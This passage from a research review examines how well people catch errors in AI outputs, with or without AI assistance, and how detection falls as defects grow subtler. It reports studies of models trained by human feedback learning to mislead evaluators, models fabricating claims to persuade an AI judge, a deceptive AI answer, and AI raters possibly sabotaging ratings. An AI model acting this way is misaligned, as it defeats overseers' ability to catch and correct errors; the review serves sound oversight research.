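| Session | Specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist | Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist |
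|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Second | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| Third | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

These shares are not catch rates, because the audit counted only errors that somebody corrected. The totals leave out every error that both the scientist and the agents overlooked. If 30 such errors by the specialists remained in the third session, the scientist's share would fall from 26% to 17%. The shares may also understate the scientist's ability, because the audit credits whoever caught an error first, and the agents may have fixed many errors before the scientist had a chance to notice them.

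The errors also varied in importance. Between 32% and 41% of all corrections, including corrections of the scientist's own mistakes, only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no repair. There were so few errors that the rise from 12% to 26% may be due to chance. The individual counts are also approximate, because two other AI models that rechecked the audit's account of who introduced, caught and fixed each error accepted 84% and 79% of the cases.

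The individual cases show more about what a person can add. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw from a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed from the results that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. In both cases, the scientist compared the results with the purpose of the experiment, while the agents more often found problems in code and logs.

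To calculate a catch rate from such records, researchers would need an independent expert to examine a random sample of the work that nobody challenged. They would also need to record what the scientist saw, because missing an error in a plot on the screen is different from missing one in a message between two agents that the scientist never opened.

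## Whether AI help raises the catch rate

Researchers can test an AI assistant as another oversight condition by comparing catch rates and false-alarm rates with and without it. But averages over all the outputs can mislead because the assistant is sometimes wrong. Suppose the analyst asks an assistant to review the refund program before she approves it. If the assistant points out that the program omits lost parcels, she will probably catch the defect. If it reports no problems, she may look less carefully than she would have alone.

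Shi and colleagues therefore split human accuracy in two. Among the questions that the AI gets wrong, q0 is the share that people get right. Among the questions that the AI gets right, q1 is the share that people get right. If the AI is right on a share a of all the questions, then

human accuracy = (1 − a) × q0 + a × q1

When the AI is usually right, overall accuracy depends much more on q1 (how often people are right when the AI is right) than on q0 (how often they are right when the AI is wrong). A small rise in q1 can therefore hide a large fall in q0. The fall matters more for oversight, because someone who is right only when the AI is right can't correct any of its mistakes.

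### Suggested answers

The study by Shi and colleagues is the largest test so far of whether AI help raises the catch rate. Its questions came from eight datasets and included whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. Raters saw the candidates in random order and without the model's confidence, so that they would not just pick the one it favoured. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

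Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These small changes conceal much larger ones. Sonnet, working alone, got 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and the published rates imply these results for committees:

| Per 1,000 questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
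| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) |
| All | 625 | 617 |

Subtasks had a similar effect. The drop from 36.2% to 21.8% on Gemini's errors, mentioned earlier, came with an 11.5-point rise on the questions Gemini got right.

On the deception questions, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these questions, a user had asked an AI system which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The system picked one that made sense only if the user was a man, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked alone correctly called this deceptive, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates did.

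The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but they seldom did. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of the sessions the rater had nothing left to answer. Subtasks could also mislead people when the model was right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only its subtasks, and three raters who started from different pre-filled facts each named a different wrong director.

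The effect of help varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions that require a web search, probably because the assistant could not search the web.

The robot tasks come closest to measuring a catch rate, since refusing an unsafe plan is much like flagging a defect. Without help, committees refused 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans, compared with 81.2% when they had candidate answers and 84.9% when they had subtasks. With help, they also refused fewer of the safe plans. One would expect both changes if help raised the raters' threshold for refusing.

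The other results measure a catch rate less directly. Most of the raters answered a question themselves instead of deciding whether to approve a finished AI answer, and being right where a model errs is a different skill from finding the flaw in its output. Also, "Sonnet wrong" refers to Sonnet's answer in a separate test, which was not always the advice that raters saw.

The comparison also can't prove that help caused the fall, because there is no record of random assignment. Majority voting does not seem to explain the fall, since individual raters were also less accurate with help. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks, averaged over the eight datasets.

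The team found and fixed two mistakes that would be easy to repeat. Some early answers had no label for the type of help, so the software counted them as unaided. On one dataset, this gave the unaided committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so help looked harmful when it was not. On the culture questions, the software discarded answers in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". This removed 26% of the unaided answers but almost none of those with subtasks, because the subtask interface controlled the format. Most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset came from this error.

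An earlier study suggested that people benefit from suggestions mainly by accepting the correct ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two best answers on questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, and people seldom overrode its errors.

### Talking to the assistant, and researching its claims

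The first experiment of this kind with a large language model looked more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, chose tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and the models of the time could not do reliably. The tasks were exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long stories with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the stories. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it.

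*Confirmation bias* offers a less flattering explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the other 60 from four options each, for a score of 55. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she uses her own answers on the 40 and the model's on the 60, she scores 40 + 39 = 79, well above her score or the model's alone. But she has corrected only the model's 14 errors on questions she already knew, and accepted its other 21. On harder questions, where she knows just 5 answers, the same strategy scores about 67, barely above the model's 65.

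The evidence for this explanation comes from transcripts of the original experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The gains therefore don't seem to have come from questioning the model at length. However, people probably send more messages about questions they find hard, so this pattern could appear whatever strategy they used. The explanation also can't account for the gains on the stories, where people did not know the answers beforehand and the number of messages made no difference.

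The same paper reports two new experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The half who had only the chat were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

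People had much more time in the main experiment. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and gave the probability that it was right. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

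GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). People with the research questions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. They could still have caught some of the wrong answers. For example, a person who rejected 4 of the 12 wrong answers and 5 of the 36 right ones would have a catch rate of 33%, but she would score only 35 out of 48 (73%) because her false alarms would outnumber her catches.

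People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In their notes, many treated the absence of a contradiction as support, which may explain the increase. One wrote that since nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", the AI must be correct. The research still helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Better research questions might have helped more, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

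### Showing evidence without a verdict

If people rely too heavily on an assistant's conclusion, one remedy is to hide the conclusion and show only what the assistant found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a task closer to oversight. People judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with help from a separate AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

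The team divided its raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the fact-checker's help, and each of the others saw a different part of its work. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When the fact-checker was wrong |
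|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% accurate, against 71.3% alone | 64.0% accurate, against 61.5% alone (not significant) |
| Verdict only | More accurate than alone | No significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% accurate | Significantly less accurate than alone |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear change | No clear change |

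Quotations alone and the verdict alone both improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, people who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than people working alone, and people who saw only quotations did somewhat better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The two rates for people working alone imply an average closer to 67%, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.) Quotations probably still help when the verdict is wrong because a rater can draw a better conclusion from an accurate quotation than the fact-checker did.

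The full output helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists also did worse when AI suggested wrong ratings for mammograms.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences when the team ran another round with the same pool of raters, who were by then more practised. The full output, with the verdict and its confidence, made people significantly worse on those sentences. People working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. A trial with beginners may therefore overstate how much an assistant will help an experienced overseer.

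These figures are also for accuracy, so the increase of four points could come from more catches, fewer false alarms or both.

### Pointing to possible defects

An assistant can also suggest specific defects for the overseer to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that quoted parts of a program and described what might be wrong with them. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers also used natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had noticed.

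The human reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some wrote their critiques from scratch, while others started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

The model caught substantially more of the planted bugs than people working alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a software library. On the natural bugs, people who started from the model's critique covered the serious problems far more completely than people working alone, but no more completely than the model alone.

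People improved the model's critiques mostly by deleting comments, and less often by adding their own. This removed some of the model's invented bugs and trivial complaints without losing many catches. With the model's help, people caught more bugs than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms.

The researchers could adjust how many problems the model listed. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more problems, which is like lowering an overseer's threshold for flagging a defect. At a similar level of invented problems, teams of people and the model wrote more complete critiques than the model alone. This suggests that the teams were better at telling real problems from invented ones, and were not just using a different threshold.

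OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Flagging them is useful, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show that reading the critique made people four times better at finding defects.

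Another trial used a much longer piece of work, a scientific paper written by AI. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out research and records every step. The team had AI write the paper about one of the system's projects and planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the records. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour to find errors in the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. The other four also had the complete records and an *audit agent*, an AI assistant that could search all of this material and answer questions about it.

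| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 of 36 (0.7%) | 3.5 of 36 (9.7%) |
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Reports that matched none | 20 | 19 |

This is a fourteenfold increase for the kind of defect people find hardest, where a claim conflicts with evidence kept somewhere else. The people with the audit agent still missed more than 90% of the planted errors in the hour they had.

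The extra catches did not come with more unmatched reports. Some of the 39 unmatched reports may be correct, because an AI-written paper probably has natural errors too, but nobody established how many. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the researcher pointed to a figure that contradicted it. An overseer who knows the material can therefore remove some of an assistant's false alarms before they reach the final list.

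With four people in each group, the size of the increase is very uncertain. Even if the assistant had no effect, everyone in one group would outscore everyone in the other about once in 35 such trials. All eight people also reviewed the same paper, so we can't tell from this trial how much the results would vary with other papers. The comparison group had neither the records nor permission to use any AI tools, and few programmers would accept those limits at work today. A better trial would give both groups the records and let the comparison group use an ordinary chatbot.

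### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI rater could judge the outputs it is confident about and leave the rest to people, instead of helping a person with every output. Jain and colleagues argue that a good combination of human and AI ratings could be more accurate than either alone, because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. They also argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become better than people overall, because AI raters may have particular weaknesses that another model could exploit, or may deliberately sabotage their ratings, and because only people can confirm that a system does what people value.

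In their experiment, the AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. Confidence was 62% or lower for the same 280 sentences, and for these the majority verdict of several people replaced the AI's.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
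| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Practice may explain part of the last two points, because the people who saw quotations worked later than those who judged the sentences alone, and some had taken part before. In the final round, practised people working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

Dividing the work by confidence is also a poor defence against an AI that is confidently wrong, because people never see the sentences it is confident about. The AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on those sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93%.

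Later researchers have found it hard to repeat this success. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over AI alone, because their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues calculated that a perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the unaided committee's would be 78.0% accurate, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better source. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, for example, one of these rules kept Sonnet's wrong answer although the committee was right, because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times.

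Those results do suggest that people contribute something a second model would not. Human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60. On seven of the eight datasets, unaided people were right more often than Gemini where Sonnet was wrong, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. Suggested answers reduce this advantage because they make people's errors more like the model's.

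### When the extra catches are worth having

The best evidence that AI help raises the catch rate comes from assistants that point to specific problems a person can check. OpenAI's critic helped people cover more of the serious bugs, but they also reported more invented ones. In a very small trial, the audit agent raised the number of planted errors found without adding unmatched reports. Quotations without a verdict made inexperienced fact-checkers more accurate, though it isn't clear that they caught more false sentences. Suggested answers seem to have lowered the catch rate on unsafe robot plans, along with the false-alarm rate.

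An assistant can still be worth using if it makes people worse on the defects it misses, as long as it finds enough of the others. Take an overseer who catches 44% of defects alone and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, like the experts in *EduPanel*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she uses an assistant that behaves as follows:

| | Assistant reports a problem | Overseer flags the output if it does | Overseer flags the output if it doesn't |
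|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 70% | 90% | 20% |
| Sound outputs | 15% | 50% | 4% |

Her catch rate is now 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, and her false-alarm rate is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 4% = 11%. She catches far more defects than before, with one extra false alarm per hundred sound outputs. However, she now misses four out of five defects that the assistant overlooks.

If the assistant finds only 20% of the defects and she trusts it just as much, her catch rate is 34%, which is lower than when she works alone. With these numbers, the assistant has to find at least 34% of the defects to raise her catch rate. An assistant that finds 70% of the planted bugs in a test could easily fall below that on the defects in daily work, particularly if it is built on the same model that wrote the programs and overlooks the same things.

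To test whether AI help raises the catch rate, researchers need a test set that includes defects the assistant finds, defects it misses, sound outputs it wrongly criticises and sound outputs it passes. They can then measure how often people flag each kind of output with and without help, and recalculate the overall catch rate whenever the assistant or the AI system under review changes.

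## How detection falls as defects become subtler

Most of the catch rates so far are averages over defects that nearly everyone finds and defects that hardly anyone finds. To predict how well people will oversee better AI systems, researchers need the catch rate at each level of difficulty. Psychologists who study vision and hearing plot such results as a *psychometric function*, a curve that shows how often people detect a signal at each strength.

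### The shape of the curve

For overseers, the curve gives the catch rate P(x) for a defect of size or visibility x:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

As defects become easier to see, the catch rate rises along an S-shaped curve with midpoint α and steepness β.

The floor of the curve, γ, is the *guessing rate*. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of how well people see small spots of light, γ is how often they report a light when there is none. The equivalent for an overseer is the false-alarm rate. The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the *lapse rate*, the share of defects that a person would miss no matter how obvious they were. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) gives a memory lapse and a sneeze as examples of causes.

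To fit the curve, researchers plant several defects at each of several sizes and mix them with defect-free outputs, which they use to estimate the guessing rate. They choose the values of α, β and λ that make the observed catches and misses most probable. Setting λ to zero is risky because a few slips on obvious defects can then distort the whole curve. Vision researchers often let λ vary between 0 and 6%, a range that *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) takes from Wichmann and Hill. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows up to 10%, partly because elderly people may be less attentive. A tired overseer's λ might exceed either limit.

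The best defect sizes to test depend on what researchers want to know. *ALINE* (2025), a machine-learning method that chooses which case to show next, picks cases near the midpoint to estimate α and β, and very easy cases to estimate the guessing and lapse rates.

A curve depends on the conditions of the test as well as on the person. The theoretical model in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) predicts that people with more at stake lapse less and have steeper curves. In its numerical example, one lapse rate falls from 21% to 1% as the stakes rise.

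### A curve for the teaching-video experts

Each planted error in *EduPanel* moved an AI score by a known number of points. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Their false-alarm rate of 10% can serve as γ.

Three catch rates are too few to determine the rest of the curve. With no lapses, the best-fitting midpoint is about 4.0 points, and with a lapse rate of 20% it is about 3.3. Both curves reproduce all three catch rates to the nearest percentage point, and even a curve with a lapse rate of 40% comes within two percentage points of each. Catch rates for larger errors would distinguish these curves, but the scale runs from 1 to 5, so no error can exceed four points. The experts missed 45% of four-point errors, but those misses were not necessarily lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns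 that people can also miss the easiest cases in a test because those cases are still hard.

The catch rate for the smallest errors is uncertain too. The fitted curves put it at about 20% for one-point errors, but the study counted AI scores within one point of the answer key as correct, so its false-alarm rate covers both exact scores and slightly wrong ones.

The formula also treats false alarms as random guesses. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of eyesight in mice, contrasts this with signal detection theory, in which false alarms depend on where the observer sets the threshold. Calculating d' for each size of error separates the experts' ability from their threshold:

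| Size of error | Catch rate | d' | Predicted catch rate at a 30% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 58% |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 70% |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 81% |

Each extra point adds about 0.35 to d'. The last column shows how much higher the whole curve would be if the same experts flagged more readily, so readers can compare curves from two studies only if both studies also report false alarms.

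The trend is plausible but not firmly established. The observed difference between the smallest and largest errors is 26 points. The margin of error for that difference would be about 27 points if the 26 planted errors were split about evenly between the three sizes and the variances matched those in the earlier catch-rate example.

### Subtlety has no natural unit in text or code

A vision researcher can halve the brightness of a light. There is no comparable way to halve the visibility of a mistake in a program. Changing one character might crash the refund program, which everyone would notice, or make it skip the lost parcels, which the analyst missed. The size of the edit is therefore a poor measure. Several other measures are possible:

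| Measure of subtlety | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | Cheap, and possible for any defect | A defect looks obvious once someone has pointed it out |
| Time an expert needs to find it | Has a real unit, minutes | Gives no value for a defect the expert never finds |
| Number of inference steps | Researchers can set it when they plant the defect | A single step for an expert may be several for a novice |
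| Catch rate in a separate group | Measures actual detection | Does not explain why a defect is hard |

Counting the inference steps needed to find a defect can leave out the hardest part, which is thinking of the right question, even though the count looks like the most objective measure of subtlety. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each silent defect took only one well-chosen test to expose, yet people resolved some of them far more often than others.

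An AI model's uncertainty can also serve as a measure of difficulty. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) plotted experts' accuracy at classifying blood cells against a model's uncertainty, since nobody knows the true difficulty of each image. This measure doesn't depend on the experts' own answers, but it would count an image as easy when the model is confidently wrong about it.

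A study cannot use its own overseers' catch rate to measure how subtle a defect is, because overseers would then catch subtle defects less often by definition. Chance alone would also make detection appear to fall as defects become subtler. Suppose that ten overseers each have a 50% chance of catching any defect, and all the defects are equally hard. If a researcher sorts the defects into thirds by how many overseers caught them, the average catch rates will still be about 67%, 50% and 33%.

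Ranking the defects with one group and measuring the catch rate with another removes this illusion. In the example, the second group would catch 50% of the defects in every third. With real defects, a falling curve in the second group would show that the same defects are hard for both groups to catch, but not what makes them hard or where a new kind of defect would rank.

None of these measures has equal intervals, so the order of the defects means more than the exact shape of the curve. A researcher can get a proper unit by varying one property within one family of defects, such as by making the refund program omit 20%, 5% or 1% of the orders. That curve would apply to missing orders, but probably not to a wrong exchange rate.

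### Errors with no warning on the surface

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, took a different approach and tested whether anything visible distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. They collected 3,019 short answers that a small Apple model running on the user's device had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They then tried to separate the two with classifiers based on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

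Both classifiers did barely better than guessing. The simpler one had an AUC of 0.55 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.57), and the more flexible one had 0.57. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged almost 99 out of 100, whether it was right or wrong.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that users have no cue they could use to protect themselves, but they did not test users, and they acknowledge that measuring the harm would require doing so. The classifiers used only surface features, whereas a user who knows the subject can judge the content. A user might also do worse than the classifiers by trusting the stated confidence. Their results contradict their claim that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than those of every comparable model, because the AUC for Google's Gemma was slightly lower, at 0.54.

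When the researchers asked each question five times and checked whether the answers agreed, the AUC rose to 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics. An overseer who reads only one answer doesn't have this information. People may also rely most on surface cues when the work is hard. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a largely qualitative study, found that evaluators relied on them more as tasks became denser.

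### Which defects survive training

Training can change the mix of defects that reviewers face. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious defects, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Suppose each round of training removes exactly the defects that reviewers catch.

| | Obvious defects | Subtle defects | Catch rate on what remains | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
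| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 32% | 68 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 24% | 52 |

The reviewers are as skilled as before, but their catch rate has fallen from 50% to about 25% because the mix of defects has become subtler. A test set of planted defects that kept the original mix would still give 50%.

In this case, training makes oversight look worse even though reviewers miss fewer defects. Training may also create convincing defects, which is more serious because missed defects could then become more common. If a reviewer approves a wrong answer because it cites a plausible source, training on that approval makes the model more likely to cite plausible sources, whether or not they exist.

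Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this second pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements, usually through a reward model that predicts them. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

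Training raised people's approval of the model's outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with another. On programs, the share of errors caught fell by 18 percentage points.

The programming result shows how training could select for defects that evaluators miss. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the errors people usually check for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while still being partly wrong.

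Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they supplied the full stories in training and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

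In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that such cuts are common in training software, and that hurried reviewers can't check a long document either. The human results still show that training can produce errors that people miss far more often, but not that well-run training does. Much seems to depend on whether the judge has enough information to recognise a correct answer, because correct answers then reliably win approval.

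### What newer experiments show

Training for approval can also make errors more numerous but less subtle. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. They rewarded each model according to how far it moved the beliefs of another AI model acting as a juror. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

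Wei and colleagues then asked saved versions of the models whether fabrications were true. Each version recognised the later fabrications more easily than the earlier ones. The juror's beliefs determined the reward, so a crude fabrication that convinced the juror received the same reward as a subtle one. Training of this kind selects for defects that get past the judge it uses, and a different judge might find them obvious. The experiment had no human jurors, so it can't show how many of the fabrications people would have caught.

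AI judges can also favour work that contains more defects. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), AI judges compared two revisions of texts with planted corruptions, one made with user feedback and one without. When a large model revised the texts, the judges consistently preferred the versions made without feedback, even though they fixed fewer corruptions. Training on such preferences would reward a model for leaving defects in place.

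### The argument about automated alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents' work would feed into an overall estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate requires fuzzy judgements, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. If reviewers systematically get these judgements wrong, the result could be a confident but wrong estimate, even though no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

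Human research contains errors too, so the argument depends on AI errors being harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Mixed: Wen and colleagues found this in a disputed experiment, while the fabrications in Wei and colleagues became easier to recognise |
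| AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes | Individual examples, but no comparison of catch rates |
| AI systems share their mistakes | Some support: in Shi and colleagues, two models' errors correlated at 0.60, against 0.41 for people and models |
| AI systems produce more work than people can review | Reviewers comment less on each line of code, but nobody knows how many more defects they miss |
| Future arguments may be too hard for people to follow | A prediction that current reviewers cannot test |

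Shared mistakes matter because ten weak pieces of evidence can look like one strong one. If each of ten safety studies has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and each study fails when it is, the chance is at least one in 20. A reviewer could find no mistake in any of the studies and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

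The argument also depends on later experience not correcting the error in time. In physics, a failed experiment can overturn a mistaken theory with little harm, whereas releasing a dangerous AI system to see what happens could be catastrophic. This premise seems reasonable for the most dangerous systems but weaker for ordinary software, where a company can try a program on a few customers and reverse the damage.

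Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that misbehaving models often state their intentions in their reasoning. Researchers could test the central comparison by giving the same reviewers human and AI research with naturally occurring errors of similar severity. Until someone does this, the argument is a good reason to look for such errors but not a basis for a numerical forecast.

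### Why better models might be easier to oversee

Fewer defects may get through with a better model, even if an overseer catches a smaller share of them, because the model may make fewer mistakes. If 10% of 1,000 outputs are defective and she catches 60% of the defects, 40 get through. If only 3% of a better model's outputs are defective and she catches 20% of the defects, 24 get through. Once fewer than 4% of outputs are defective, fewer than 40 defects get through even if she catches none. This benefit disappears if the company then uses the model for ten times as much work, or for work where each defect does more harm.

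Developers can also train against defects they know how to recognise. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty for misconduct. They could apply the penalty because each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which another model could use to check the claims. Improving a model's ability to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

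A model may also explain its work more clearly, but clear explanations are useful only if they help people find faults. In Kaufman and Murali's study, even accurate explanations did not significantly improve programmers' judgements.

Machine-checked proofs are a stronger form of help, because a simple program can check every step and reject any invalid one, however long or persuasive the proof is. The overseer then has to check only that the theorem expresses what she wanted to know, which can still be difficult. For example, a model could give a valid proof that the refund program pays every customer whose delivery date was late, but the theorem would not cover lost parcels, because they have no delivery date. Many judgements about AI safety also have no agreed mathematical statement to prove.

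### What today's curves can predict

To forecast what share of defects people will catch in a new AI system's outputs, you need both their psychometric function and the mix of defect sizes that the system produces. The experts in *EduPanel* would catch about 42% of errors if every error size were equally common. With the same ability, they would catch 34% if 70% were two-point errors, 20% three-point and 10% four-point.

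Researchers can reasonably use a curve of catch rate against defect size to estimate catch rates between the sizes they tested, for the same kind of defect and under similar conditions. For defects smaller than any they tested, they can expect the catch rate to fall towards the false-alarm rate, but they can't tell how quickly.

Extending the curve to a different kind of defect is much less safe. A person's results on arithmetic slips are weak evidence of whether she would notice a missing requirement, even if experts rate the two as equally subtle. A catch rate that falls over several generations of models also doesn't establish that defects are getting subtler, because the tasks, the tools and the reviewers' effort may have changed as well. Researchers can check for this by having the same reviewers examine a fixed set of older defects alongside natural defects from each new model. If the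 catch rate falls only on the new defects, the defects have become harder to find. If it falls on both, the reviewers or their working conditions have probably changed.

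## What measured catch rates imply for the design of oversight

Having more people check each output can raise a low catch rate, but how much it helps depends on whether they miss the same defects.

Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of defects and flags 10% of sound outputs, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. She misses the other 56% of defects. If three such reviewers miss defects independently, all three will miss the same 18% of defects (0.56³ ≈ 0.18), and at least one will catch the remaining 82%.

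Suppose the 44% is an average over two kinds of defect, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious half and 8% of the subtle half. The chance that all three reviewers miss a defect is 0.2³ ≈ 1% for an obvious one and 0.92³ ≈ 78% for a subtle one. Together they catch 99% of the obvious defects and 22% of the subtle ones, or 61% overall.

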